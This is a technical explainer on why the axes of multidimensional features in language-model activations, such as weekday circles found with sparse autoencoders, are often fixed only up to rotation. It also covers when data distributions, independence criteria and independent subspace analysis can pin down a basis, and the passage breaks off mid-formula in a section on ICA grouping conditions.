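# Rotation ambiguity inside multidimensional features, and when the data fix a basis

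## Feature blocks and why their axes can be arbitrary

A neural network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it represents the input as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. An activation is a vector x with d dimensions, where d = 4,096 in a mid-sized language model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to break activations down into *features*, parts that each track one property of the input, such as whether a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or whether a word names a day of the week. One number is enough to describe some features, but others need two or more. It may then be unclear whether the individual numbers mean anything, or whether a different set of axes would describe the feature equally well.

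In the simplest picture, each feature has one direction in activation space. If w is a unit vector and f is the strength of the feature on some input, the feature adds fw to the activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs. The survey also lists features that do not fit this picture, including circles for weekdays and months and a spiral for numbers.

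The usual tool for finding directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a matrix E turns the activation x into m strengths, ReLU(Ex), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix D, whose m columns are the dictionary directions, rebuilds the activation as D·ReLU(Ex). Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the number of non-zero strengths.

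Using SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle. Two dictionary directions could span the plane containing the circle, but most points would then need both at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many directions fanned out around the plane. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, contrast this tiling with newer models that can switch on a whole circle as one unit.

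A *block* is a low-dimensional subspace of activation space that is treated as one feature. A *frame* for a block of dimension b is an ordered set of b orthogonal unit vectors that span it. These vectors form the columns of a d × b matrix V, so VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. A point in the block has b coordinates relative to the frame, which form its *coefficient vector* z, and the block contributes Vz to the activation. The whole activation is the sum of the active blocks' contributions, plus whatever the blocks don't capture. When b = 1, the frame is a single unit vector, and we can choose only its sign. When b ≥ 2, we can also rotate the frame within the block.

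### The rotation identity

Let Q be an orthogonal b × b matrix, meaning that QᵀQ = I. Such a matrix turns the block, or reflects it, without changing any length or angle. (The word "rotation" covers both cases; a "proper rotation" involves no reflection.) Slip QᵀQ between V and z and the product stays the same:

Vz = V(QᵀQ)z = (VQᵀ)(Qz).

The right-hand side multiplies a different matrix, VQᵀ, by a different list of coefficients, Qz. The new matrix is also a frame for the same block, because its columns are combinations of the old ones and are orthonormal: (VQᵀ)ᵀ(VQᵀ) = QVᵀVQᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

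The vectors v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) form a frame for a plane in three-dimensional space, and a point in that plane has coefficients (2, 1). The matrix Q, with rows (0.866, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.866), is a rotation by 30 degrees. Applying Q gives the new coefficients 0.866·2 − 0.5·1 = 1.232 and 0.5·2 + 0.866·1 = 1.866. The new axes are 0.866v₁ − 0.5v₂ and 0.5v₁ + 0.866v₂.

| | First axis | Second axis | Coefficients | Activation |
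|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old frame | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.6, 0.8) |
| New frame | (0.866, −0.3, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.520, 0.693) | (1.232, 1.866) | (2, 0.6, 0.8) |

The frame has turned 30 degrees one way and the coefficients 30 degrees the other way, so the two rotations cancel. The coefficient vector has length √5 in both rows. An observer cannot tell from the activation (2, 0.6, 0.8) alone which row produced it.

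The identity also covers every change of frame. If V and W are two frames for one block, then Q = WᵀV is orthogonal and W = VQᵀ. All frames for the block share the matrix P = VVᵀ, which projects any activation onto the block, because replacing V by VQᵀ leaves P unchanged. In a plane, choosing a frame means choosing one angle and possibly a reflection. In b dimensions, it means choosing b(b − 1)/2 angles, so a 70-dimensional block has 2,415 free angles.

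*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) writes the same identity with rows in place of columns, and takes the subspace, with no particular basis, as its unit of analysis. This is a sensible way to set up a model, but it does not show whether the data single out some axes, because the identity holds for all data, including data with obvious axes.

### Knowing the plane without knowing its axes

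Identifying a subspace means determining P, while identifying a basis means determining V, perhaps up to harmless changes such as the order and signs of its columns. P can be fully determined even when V is not.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a family of prediction tasks in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. The tasks' weight vectors all have the form w = Uβ, where U is a frame shared by every task and β is a short list of coefficients specific to each task. Given the covariance of the inputs and enough varied tasks, the data determine the span of U but not U itself, because replacing U with UR and β with Rᵀβ leaves the predictions unchanged for any orthogonal R. Tang and colleagues call this identifiability up to rotation.

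Their experiment on Llama-3-8B used only the subspace, without choosing axes within it. They lowered the model's accuracy by giving it prompts with inconsistent examples, then copied in one component of the activation from an intact prompt. A component with 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while the component in all the remaining dimensions restored none. Copying a component adds P(x_intact − x_corrupted) to the corrupted activation. Since this operation depends only on the projection P, the result would be the same in every frame, so it is evidence about where the information sits but not about any one of the 70 or so axes.

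Interpreters often want to label the individual axes of a feature block, but those labels can depend on how the axes are rotated. In an idealised weekday feature, seven points are evenly spaced round a circle in calendar order. If the first axis points midway between Saturday and Sunday, those days have a first coefficient of 0.90, Friday and Monday have 0.22, Thursday and Tuesday have −0.62, and Wednesday has −1. An interpreter might therefore label it a weekend axis. Rotating the axes three-sevenths of a circle forward in calendar order gives Tuesday and Wednesday the 0.90 coefficients instead, which makes the first axis a Tuesday-and-Wednesday axis even though the points have not moved.

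Saying "the first axis encodes weekend" requires a reason to prefer one choice of axes over the others. Saying "these seven points lie in calendar order on a circle" does not, because that depends only on distances and angles. Both are computed from dot products, which every rotation Q preserves: (Qz)ᵀ(Qz′) = zᵀQᵀQz′ = zᵀz′. Reflections also preserve dot products, but they reverse whether the days run clockwise. The weaker claim that some direction in the plane separates Saturday and Sunday from midweek also holds for any choice of axes, but it doesn't justify calling that direction one of the feature's own axes.

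Chris Olah made a similar distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Each ray from the origin through a point of a multidimensional feature has a fixed meaning, and someone who cares about one property can work with one ray. But there are infinitely many rays, and none is privileged. Olah left open whether such a feature might still have a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describes it especially naturally.

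### White is weaker than rotation-invariant

Whether a block has such a basis depends on the shape of the cloud of points that its coefficient vectors form over many inputs. If the cloud is a cross, most people would lay the axes along its arms, but if it is perfectly round, its shape gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

A distribution of coefficients is *rotation-invariant*, or spherical, if Qz has the same distribution as z for every orthogonal Q. It is *white* if its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so every coefficient has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The standard two-dimensional Gaussian, which *Independent vector analysis* (2025) uses as its example, is both. Its density depends only on the length of z, so rotation leaves it unchanged.

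Every rotation-invariant distribution with finite variance is white after a change of scale. Its mean must be zero, because zero is the only vector that every rotation leaves unchanged, and its variance must be equal in all directions. But a white distribution need not be rotation-invariant. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) illustrates uncorrelated but dependent variables with data that fall with equal probability on (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If these points are multiplied by √2, each coefficient is ±√2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1. The covariance between the two coefficients is 0, so the data are white. Rotating the data by 45 degrees moves the points to (±1, ±1), which changes the distribution but not its covariance matrix.

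But the two sets of points differ. The average fourth power of the first coefficient is 2 before the rotation and 1 after it, so a statistic beyond the covariance can distinguish the two frames. The Gaussian is special here because its mean and covariance determine the rest of its distribution.

White data have a rotationally symmetric covariance, but their full distribution need not be rotationally symmetric. If the covariance of a block is the identity matrix, it cannot determine the axes, and an analyst still has to check whether the rest of the distribution does.

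### Whitening, and what happens without an inner product

Many methods begin by *whitening* the data, which means subtracting the mean and multiplying by a matrix W so that the result has identity covariance. If Σ is the covariance of the original coefficients, W must satisfy WΣWᵀ = I. One solution is Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root. If the coefficients are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, this matrix halves the first and leaves the second unchanged. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that the solutions are exactly the matrices W = QΣ^(−1/2) with Q orthogonal, so there are infinitely many. The paper compares five in common use and finds that each is optimal by some criterion. Taking Q = I keeps the whitened variables as close as possible to the originals, while whitening by principal components concentrates as much of the original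 variation as possible in the first few variables. The axes that a whitening routine produces therefore depend partly on the criterion behind it.

*A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes the same ambiguity, starting from the sources. Suppose white sources pass through an unknown mixing matrix. Any such matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then a second rotation. The first rotation cancels out in the covariance of the mixed data, so the covariance reveals only the stretch and the second rotation.

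Whitening also changes the geometry. In the example with variances 4 and 1, it can turn an ellipse into a circle. Whether the points "really" lie on a circle then depends on how one measures lengths and angles, in other words on the choice of inner product. The definition of a frame already uses one, since it asks for unit lengths and right angles. Drop that requirement, and any invertible matrix A can take the place of Q:

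Vz = (VA⁻¹)(Az).

The axes may now lean and stretch as well as turn. In a plane the freedom grows from one angle to four numbers.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map preserves the span of a set of vectors, its dimension and how subspaces intersect. Angles require an inner product, at least up to overall scale, and lengths and distances require the scale too. An invertible linear map would therefore keep the weekday points in calendar order around a closed curve, but it might not keep the curve circular or the points evenly spaced.

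How seriously to take the wider ambiguity depends on the network. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, read from and write to a shared vector through linear maps. Applying an invertible map to that vector and compensating in the weights would therefore give the same function in different coordinates. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), Yao and colleagues make the same argument against treating the ordinary dot product as canonical. The argument somewhat overstates the freedom to change coordinates in models that divide the shared vector by its length at each layer, because that step commutes with rotations but not with a general stretch. Yao and colleagues also consider the reply that training produces one particular set of weights,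 whose geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but add that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

Most analyses use the ordinary dot product, often without comment. An SAE does so when it measures its error by squared distance. This choice reduces the ambiguity inside a block to rotations. Yao and colleagues point out that penalizing each coefficient separately reduces it further, to reorderings and changes of sign. A method with such a penalty will return definite axes for any block. But if the distribution of the coefficients is rotation-invariant, the average penalty is the same however the axes are rotated, and the axes the method returns depend on the random starting point or on chance variation in a finite sample. The fact that a method returns axes is therefore weak evidence that the feature has any.

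## Work out which rotations the data cannot detect

No amount of data can detect a rotation of a block that leaves the cloud of coefficient vectors unchanged. For example, a square cloud looks the same after a quarter turn but not after an eighth of a turn. Listing the undetectable rotations shows how much freedom remains in the choice of axes.

The coefficient vector z has distribution μ, and Qz has distribution Qμ. The *residual symmetry group* G of μ is the set of all rotations Q for which Qμ = μ. These rotations form a group because undoing one, or applying two in a row, also leaves μ unchanged. For the four equally likely points (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), the example of white data above, G does not include the 45-degree turn. It has eight members: turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections in the two axes and the two diagonals.

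### If the distribution is known

Suppose an analyst knows μ, observes the contributions y = Vz of one block, and wants to find the frame V. If the coefficient vectors span the whole coefficient space, the frames that fit the data are exactly VQᵀ with Q in G.

Every frame VQᵀ with Q in G fits the data. For any such Q, Qz has the same distribution μ as z, and by the rotation identity, the frame VQᵀ with coefficients Qz produces the observed data.

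These are the only frames that reproduce the data with coefficients distributed as μ. Let W be any such frame. Because the data fill the block, W must span it, so W = VQᵀ with Q = WᵀV. The coefficients relative to W are Wᵀy = WᵀVz = Qz. By assumption these have distribution μ, so Qμ = μ and Q is in G.

Different members of G give different frames, so there are as many surviving frames as members of G. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a much more general version, in which any one-to-one function can replace V. Their result also covers noisy data if the noise has a fixed distribution and does not hide differences between the noiseless distributions.

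| Distribution of the coefficients | Members of G | Number in the plane | Number in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | all rotations | infinite | infinite |
| Uniform on a circle or sphere | all rotations | infinite | infinite |
| Centred Gaussian, all variances different | 2^b sign flips | 4 | 8 |
| Independent, identically distributed, symmetric, non-Gaussian | 2^b·b! signed permutations | 8 | 48 |
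| Independent, identically distributed, skewed | b! reorderings | 2 | 6 |
| Equally likely corners of a regular n-gon | n turns and n reflections | 2n | (plane only) |
| Lopsided, with no symmetry at all | the identity | 1 | 1 |

For a Gaussian with different variances, the covariance matrix Λ is diagonal, with the variances λ₁, …, λ_b as its entries. Rotation by Q turns Λ into QΛQᵀ, so Q is in G only if QΛ = ΛQ, which means Q_ij λ_j = λ_i Q_ij for every i and j. If λ_i and λ_j differ, Q_ij must be zero. When all the variances differ, Q must therefore be diagonal with entries ±1. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, point out that this argument fails for two coordinates with equal variances. With variances 4, 1 and 1, for example, the data fix the first axis up to sign, but the other two can rotate freely in their plane.

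Two independent coefficients that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and three fill a cube. The cube has 48 symmetries, all of them signed permutations, which reorder the axes and can flip some of them. By Comon's theorem, if at most one of the independent coefficients is Gaussian, only signed permutations keep them independent, so no other rotation belongs to G. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) proves the theorem in full. If a coefficient is skewed, flipping its sign is detectable because the long tail moves to the other side.

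The idealised weekday feature, with seven equally likely points, has 14 rotations in its group. If the known distribution has a point at (1, 0), the first axis can point at any of the seven days, and the second axis can lie on either side of the first. This count treats the points as unlabelled. If the distribution μ is lopsided, knowing it determines the frame completely. Lopsided distributions are easy to construct and probably common in practice.

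In the plane, G is either finite or contains every rotation. If G is infinite, it contains proper rotations through arbitrarily small angles. Repeating these gets arbitrarily close to any angle, so μ is rotation-invariant. In three or more dimensions there are intermediate cases, such as the example with variances 4, 1 and 1.

### If the distribution is unknown

An analyst who has found a block in a language model does not know μ. The data are points in the block, and they become coefficients only after the analyst chooses a frame. The analyst can at most assume that μ belongs to some class C of distributions, such as those with independent coefficients.

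The proof above needs only a small change. If a frame W = VQᵀ reproduces the data, the coefficients relative to W have the distribution Qμ. The analyst can reject W if and only if Qμ lies outside C, so the admissible rotations are those Q for which Qμ is in C.

If C contains only μ, the admissible rotations are the members of G. If C contains every distribution, all rotations are admissible, because Qμ is always a distribution. The data then cannot determine a basis, however asymmetric they are.

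The second result holds even for lopsided data, whose axes are often easy to see. Suppose the coefficients are (3, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each a third of the time. These points have different lengths, so a rotation that preserves the distribution must leave each point where it is, and only the identity does. Someone who knows μ can therefore recover the frame uniquely. If the axes are turned by 30 degrees, as in the worked example of the rotation identity, the coefficients become (2.598, 1.5), (−0.5, 0.866) and (0, 0), each a third of the time. This is also a valid distribution, and with the turned frame it fits the data just as well.

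Most people would still prefer the first description, because it never has more than one non-zero coefficient at a time. That preference is an assumption about what makes axes good, equivalent to letting C be the distributions with at most one non-zero coefficient. A rotation is then admissible only if it maps both (3, 0) and (0, 1) onto the axes. Only the eight signed permutations do this, so the analyst has found the axes up to their order and signs.

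*Principal component analysis* (PCA) instead chooses perpendicular axes along which the coefficients are uncorrelated. The two coefficients in the example have variances 2 and 2/9 and a covariance of −1/3, so the principal axes lie about 10 degrees from the sparse axes. Both criteria are reasonable and give a definite answer, but the three points give no reason to prefer one over the other.

A preferred basis therefore requires asymmetry, because a rotation Q in G leaves μ unchanged, so Qμ meets any criterion that μ meets. Asymmetry alone is not sufficient, because someone still has to supply the criterion.

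Which rotations can be ruled out from the same data depends on what the analyst assumes about the distribution. For example, the data might come from a centred Gaussian with variances 4 and 1. An analyst who assumes exactly this distribution cannot distinguish between four sign flips. One who assumes a Gaussian with uncorrelated coefficients, but does not know which variance is larger, cannot distinguish between eight signed permutations. One who allows a Gaussian with any covariance cannot rule out any rotation, because a rotated Gaussian is still Gaussian.

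Admissible rotations need not form a group. If C contains only a lopsided μ and a copy of it turned by 30 degrees, a 30-degree turn is admissible but a 60-degree turn is not.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general theorem has the same form. A change of coordinates is undetectable exactly when it turns one permitted distribution into another and one permitted function into another. They use this to compare factor analysis and independent component analysis (ICA), two classical models that write the data as a matrix times hidden coefficients. Factor analysis fixes the coefficients as standard Gaussians, so rescaling them is detectable because it changes their distribution, but rotating them is not. ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian coefficients. Rescaling these gives another permitted distribution and so is undetectable, while rotation is generally detectable. Assuming unit-length axes rules out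 rescaling for a frame, as fixing the variances does in factor analysis.

### Supplying a criterion

Some methods for learning blocks provide no criterion for choosing a frame. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies block-sparse featurizers, newer models that switch a whole block on or off, to networks that control robots. As the paper notes, rotating the encoder along with the frame and the coefficients also leaves the norm of every block unchanged. The norm of the coefficient vector determines whether a block is active, so the objective does not favor one frame over another. In effect, C contains every distribution. Selecting each coordinate separately would provide a criterion, but would split the block into ordinary one-dimensional features.

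After training, Fel and colleagues choose a basis for each block by fitting PCA to the block's contributions. They then read the coefficients along the principal axes, which puts the directions of greatest variation first. This is a sensible convention for displaying a block. If the variances really differ, it supports the claim that the block varies most along the first axis. It does not support the claim that the network treats that axis as a separate feature.

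A criterion that applies to the frame instead of the coefficients can produce unique axes even for perfectly round data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes an old constraint from factor analysis, which requires the matrix to have zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it. In the earlier example of a plane in three dimensions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) is the only frame that meets this requirement. But the requirement ties the first axis to the first coordinate of the data, which is a problem, according to the paper, if that coordinate has no special status. The coordinates of an activation are usually numbered arbitrarily, so axes made unique in this way give little information about the feature.

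The same paper distinguishes identifiability from interpretability. For instance, the factors that PCA finds are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation. Even after showing mathematically that a criterion leaves only one frame, up to order and signs, we need other evidence, such as labels, to tell whether the axes correspond to meaningful concepts.

An analyst does not always need a unique frame. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if two groups who fit equivalent models to the same data always get the same result. If two groups use different frames for one block and each generates an activation from the coefficients (1, 0), they will generally get different activations, because each group moves one unit along its own first axis. They will agree if they instead measure the distance between two observed activations within the block. A claim about a feature must likewise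 hold in every admissible frame.

### Round distributions

If μ is rotation-invariant, no criterion based on the coefficients can help. These distributions have a simple structure. Delmas (2025), in *Background on real and complex elliptically symmetric distributions*, gives several equivalent definitions, of which the most useful here is

z = Ru,

where u is a random direction, uniform on the unit sphere, and R is a random length independent of u. Any distribution of lengths will do. If R is always 1, the points lie on a ring or sphere. If R² has a chi-squared distribution with b degrees of freedom, the result is the standard Gaussian. A rotation replaces u by Qu, which is also uniform and independent of R, so nothing changes.

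Another of the equivalent definitions requires the coefficient to have the same distribution along every unit vector. An analyst can check this by projecting the points onto many directions in the block and comparing the histograms. Equal variances are not enough, as the four-point example showed.

Checking only the angles of the points is not enough either. Let two coefficients be independent, each with density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴). Their ratio has a Cauchy distribution, which is what a uniform angle produces, so a histogram of the angles is flat. But the distribution is not round, because the angle depends on the distance from the origin. Points far from the origin tend to lie near the axes, since the two coefficients are seldom both large, while points close to the origin lie slightly more often near the diagonals.

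A finite sample from a round distribution is never exactly round, and its symmetry group almost always contains only the identity. With 1,000 points from a standard Gaussian in the plane, the sample variance along a given direction is typically off by about 4.5%. G is the symmetry group of the distribution the data came from, so an analyst has to check whether the sample's asymmetry is larger than chance would produce.

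### Independent coefficients and the Gaussian

Independence is a natural criterion for good axes, since it means that one coefficient's value carries no information about the others. Rotation-invariant distributions meet this criterion in only one case. The *Herschel–Maxwell theorem* states that if a random vector with two or more coordinates is rotation-invariant and its coordinates are independent, then each coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero and all have the same variance, which may be zero. *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (Mukherjee, 2017) recounts that the astronomer John Herschel reached this conclusion about errors in measuring positions, and James Clerk Maxwell later reached it about the velocities of gas particles.

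Bonnin (2025), in *Characterization of Gaussian Tensor Ensembles*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that z has a smooth, positive density f. Independence makes f a product of functions of one variable each, so

ln f(z) = g₁(z₁) + … + g_b(z_b).

Rotation invariance makes f depend only on the length of z, so ln f(z) = ψ(‖z‖²) for some function ψ. Differentiating both expressions with respect to z₁ gives

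g₁′(z₁) = 2z₁ψ′(‖z‖²).

If z₂ changes while z₁ stays fixed, the left side stays the same but ‖z‖² changes. So ψ′ must be constant, and f(z) = exp(a‖z‖² + c) for some constants a and c. The constant a must be negative for f to integrate to 1. This is the density of a Gaussian with variance −1/(2a) in every direction.

For a distribution without such a density, Bonnin adds a little independent Gaussian noise. The sum is still rotation-invariant with independent coordinates, and it has a smooth density, so it is Gaussian. Letting the noise shrink to zero shows that the original vector is Gaussian too.

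Mukherjee gives another argument, for coordinates with finite variance, that makes the result less surprising. Any n independent copies of one coordinate also form a rotation-invariant vector, and one rotation makes the first new coordinate equal to their sum divided by √n. This scaled sum must therefore have the same distribution as a single copy for every n. By the central limit theorem, it approaches a Gaussian as n grows, so the single copy must be Gaussian.

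The theorem needs at least two coordinates. With only one, independence holds trivially and rotation invariance means only that z and −z have the same distribution. Bonnin's counterexample is a variable that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability.

The theorem has two consequences for a feature block. First, if the coefficients are independent and not all Gaussian in some frame, the block cannot be round, so at least some rotations are detectable. In the plane, this makes G finite. Second, if a block is round but not Gaussian, its coefficients are dependent in every frame, so no choice of axes splits it into independent features. On a ring of radius 1, for example, if the first coefficient is 0.9, the second must be about 0.44 or −0.44.

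A weaker assumption can often replace full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that *pairwise mean independence* is generally enough to determine the axes up to order and scale. This condition requires only that learning one coefficient does not change the expected value of another, though it may change the other's spread. If the condition fails for even one ordered pair of coefficients, the cumulants (higher-order counterparts of the covariance) of any single order from the third upwards generally no longer determine the axes.

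Every round distribution with a finite mean is pairwise mean independent, because flipping the sign of one coefficient leaves the distribution unchanged, so that coefficient must average zero whatever the value of another. The ring therefore meets the condition, but it has no preferred axes. The theorem of Ribot and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring the distribution to be sufficiently general, so an analyst who uses it must check that the block is not one of the exceptions.

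### Stretched round distributions

Multiplying a spherical vector by a matrix, and perhaps shifting it, gives a vector with an *elliptical* distribution. If the distribution has a density, its contours are ellipses or, in higher dimensions, ellipsoids. Without the shift, x = As, where s is spherical with identity covariance. For any orthogonal matrix Q, Qs has the same distribution as s, so A and AQ produce the same distribution of x. The data can therefore determine AAᵀ, the covariance of x, but not A itself.

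Mesters and Zwiernik state this limit for a model written the other way round, AY = ε, where Y is the observed vector and ε is a vector of hidden errors with identity covariance. They let ε be a uniform random direction times an independent random scale. (They call such errors elliptical, but with identity covariance they are spherical in the sense used here.) They say that the data can then, at best, narrow A down to the set of matrices QA with Q orthogonal.

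This limit applies to a general matrix A, whose columns need not be perpendicular, so it holds even though an ellipse has a long axis and a short one. Suppose A has columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the hidden coefficients by 45 degrees can replace these columns with (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which both have length 1.58 and are not perpendicular. In both cases AAᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the ellipse is the same. An analyst who requires perpendicular axes and uncorrelated coefficients can still identify the long and short axes, but no analyst can tell from this distribution whether the network combined two features along oblique directions.

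The ambiguity can disappear if the coordinates do not all share one random scale. Mesters and Zwiernik also consider errors in which each coordinate of the random direction has its own scale, so one coordinate can have much heavier tails than another. Under a further condition on the higher moments, they recover A up to the order and signs of its rows, even though the errors are still not independent.

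## Check whether the block splits into smaller parts

A block may contain several features that vary independently. Separating them removes much of the freedom to rotate, so it is worth trying before asking about individual axes. Suppose a three-dimensional block represents the day of the week as a ring in a plane and the formality of the text as a position along a line perpendicular to that plane, and that formality is independent of the day. A frame for the whole block has three free angles. Separating the formality line from the weekday plane leaves only the angle within the plane free. Independence is therefore a reason to talk about a formality axis, but it doesn't single out any axes within the plane.

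Splitting can remove more free angles from a larger block. A ten-dimensional block has 45 free angles. If it splits into perpendicular parts with 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 dimensions, only 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 remain.

### Independent subspace analysis

ICA is used to find single coefficients that are independent of one another. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) showed that the result is unique when described as a set of lines, ignoring the lengths and signs of the vectors along them. This description also allows planes and larger subspaces in place of some lines. In Cardoso's example, a recording of heart signals from a pregnant woman, the mother's heartbeat took up a plane and the foetus's took up a line.

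Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components* (2014), explain why it is right to look for the subspace that a part spans. The data can reveal only that subspace, because the coefficients can absorb any invertible change of axes within the part. They add that a part's dimension need not match the number of things that produce it. Splitting a two-dimensional part into two coefficients may therefore have no physical meaning.

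Some early methods required the analyst to choose the dimension of the parts in advance. A wrong choice still produces an answer, but the answer depends on the algorithm. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) removed this requirement. Theis calls Y an *independent component* of a random vector X if X = A(Y, Z) for some invertible matrix A and some Z independent of Y. A vector is *irreducible* if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. *Independent subspace analysis* (ISA) means splitting X into independent irreducible parts, whatever their dimensions.

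The split is unique only if we require each part to be irreducible. For example, we can group four independent skewed coefficients into two independent planes by pairing the first with the second and the third with the fourth, or the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Irreducibility rules out both groupings, because each plane splits further into two lines.

Theis proved that every random vector with finite covariance has such a decomposition, and that it is unique up to reordering parts of equal dimension and applying an invertible linear map within each part. If several parts are Gaussian, we must treat them as one subspace, within which any invertible linear map is allowed. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2006) notes that whitening the data first reduces the invertible maps within the parts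 to rotations.

A standard Gaussian plane has independent coefficients in every orthonormal basis, so rotation ambiguity remains in the Gaussian subspace of a feature block. It also remains in irreducible parts with two or more dimensions.

An irreducible part doesn't have to be round, either. Theis tested an ISA algorithm on clouds of points shaped like letters. The algorithm recovered the letters, but rotated and slanted, because rotating or slanting a letter doesn't affect its independence from the other parts.

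### Why the parts are unique

Theis's proof sketch reduces the theorem to the claim that any irreducible independent component of the data must be one of the parts already found, up to an invertible map. In the central case, the data consist of an irreducible part S₁ and a smaller part S₂, and another component with the same dimension as S₁ is written as X = A₁S₁ + A₂S₂. Theis uses linear algebra to show that A₁ is invertible, then factorises the characteristic function, E[exp(itᵀS)], to show that A₂ is zero, which leaves X = A₁S₁.

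A different argument for white data makes it easier to see why irreducibility and the Gaussian exception matter. It uses the *cumulant generating function*

K(t) = ln E[exp(tᵀz)],

whose derivatives at t = 0 are the cumulants, and assumes that K is finite near zero. Independent parts of white data are perpendicular. Garrote-López and Stephenson show that two parts are independent exactly when every cumulant that involves both is zero. Equivalently, K is a sum of two functions, one for each part's coordinates. The matrix H(t) of second derivatives of K then has no entries linking the two parts.

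Suppose there are two decompositions, and let U₁ be a part from one and U₂ a part from the other, with projections P₁ and P₂. Since H(t) links neither part to the rest of the space, it commutes with both projections and hence with P₁P₂P₁. The eigenvalues of P₁P₂P₁ on U₁ are cos²θ for the angles θ between U₁ and U₂.

If some directions in U₁ are closer to U₂ than others, the eigenvalues differ. H(t) cannot link eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, so U₁ would split into independent pieces, which contradicts its irreducibility. The same argument applies to U₂.

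The remaining possibility is that every direction in U₁ makes the same angle with U₂. If that angle is strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, the second derivatives of K within U₁ must match its second derivatives along some directions outside U₁. The derivatives within U₁ depend only on the coordinates of t inside U₁, and the others depend only on the coordinates outside it, so they can match everywhere only if they are constant. K is then quadratic on U₁, which makes that part Gaussian. So if no part is Gaussian, U₁ and U₂ are either identical or perpendicular, and the two decompositions contain the same subspaces.

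In *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007), Gutch and Theis sketched a proof of uniqueness that does not restrict the dimensions of the parts. In *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012), they proved uniqueness for vectors with finite covariance and pointed out that the data also determine the dimensions of the parts. The number and size of the irreducible parts are thus properties of the distribution, whereas an analyst running PCA usually has to choose how many components to keep.

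### Finding the parts in practice

Theis ran three ICA programs, FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax, on data that combined a two-dimensional irreducible part with one independent coefficient. The programs assume three independent coefficients, which these data do not have, and in 100 runs none of them recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax still separated the two parts. One of their outputs was the single coefficient, and the other two together made up the two-dimensional part. So even when an ICA program finds the right two-dimensional part, the axes it returns inside that part may be arbitrary.

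JADE succeeds because it whitens the data, arranges their fourth-order cumulants into a set of matrices, and looks for one rotation that makes all these matrices as nearly diagonal as possible. If the data have independent parts, some rotation makes the matrices block-diagonal, with one square of non-zero entries for each part. Theis proved that such a rotation is a local optimum of JADE's criterion, provided the axes within each part are also the best available. Theis's algorithm, SJADE, runs the same search and then reorders the axes to gather the remaining non-zero entries into squares.

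Real estimates are never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which an entry counts as zero. In one test, SJADE received 10,000 samples of data with parts of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 dimensions. It wrongly split one of the two-dimensional parts in two, and so reported parts of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 dimensions. Theis found the result quite sensitive to the threshold. In an easier test with five dimensions and 100,000 samples, SJADE separated the parts almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs. Since SJADE can make mistakes, a reported split is a hypothesis to check, for example by testing on new data whether the parts are independent.

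Szabó and colleagues studied when it is enough to run ordinary ICA and then search for the best way to group its outputs. Their condition involves *entropy*, H(u) = −∫ p(u) ln p(u) du, which is low when a variable's distribution p is concentrated. If a part has coefficients u₁, …, u_b, the condition is

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_b u_b) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_b²H(u_b)

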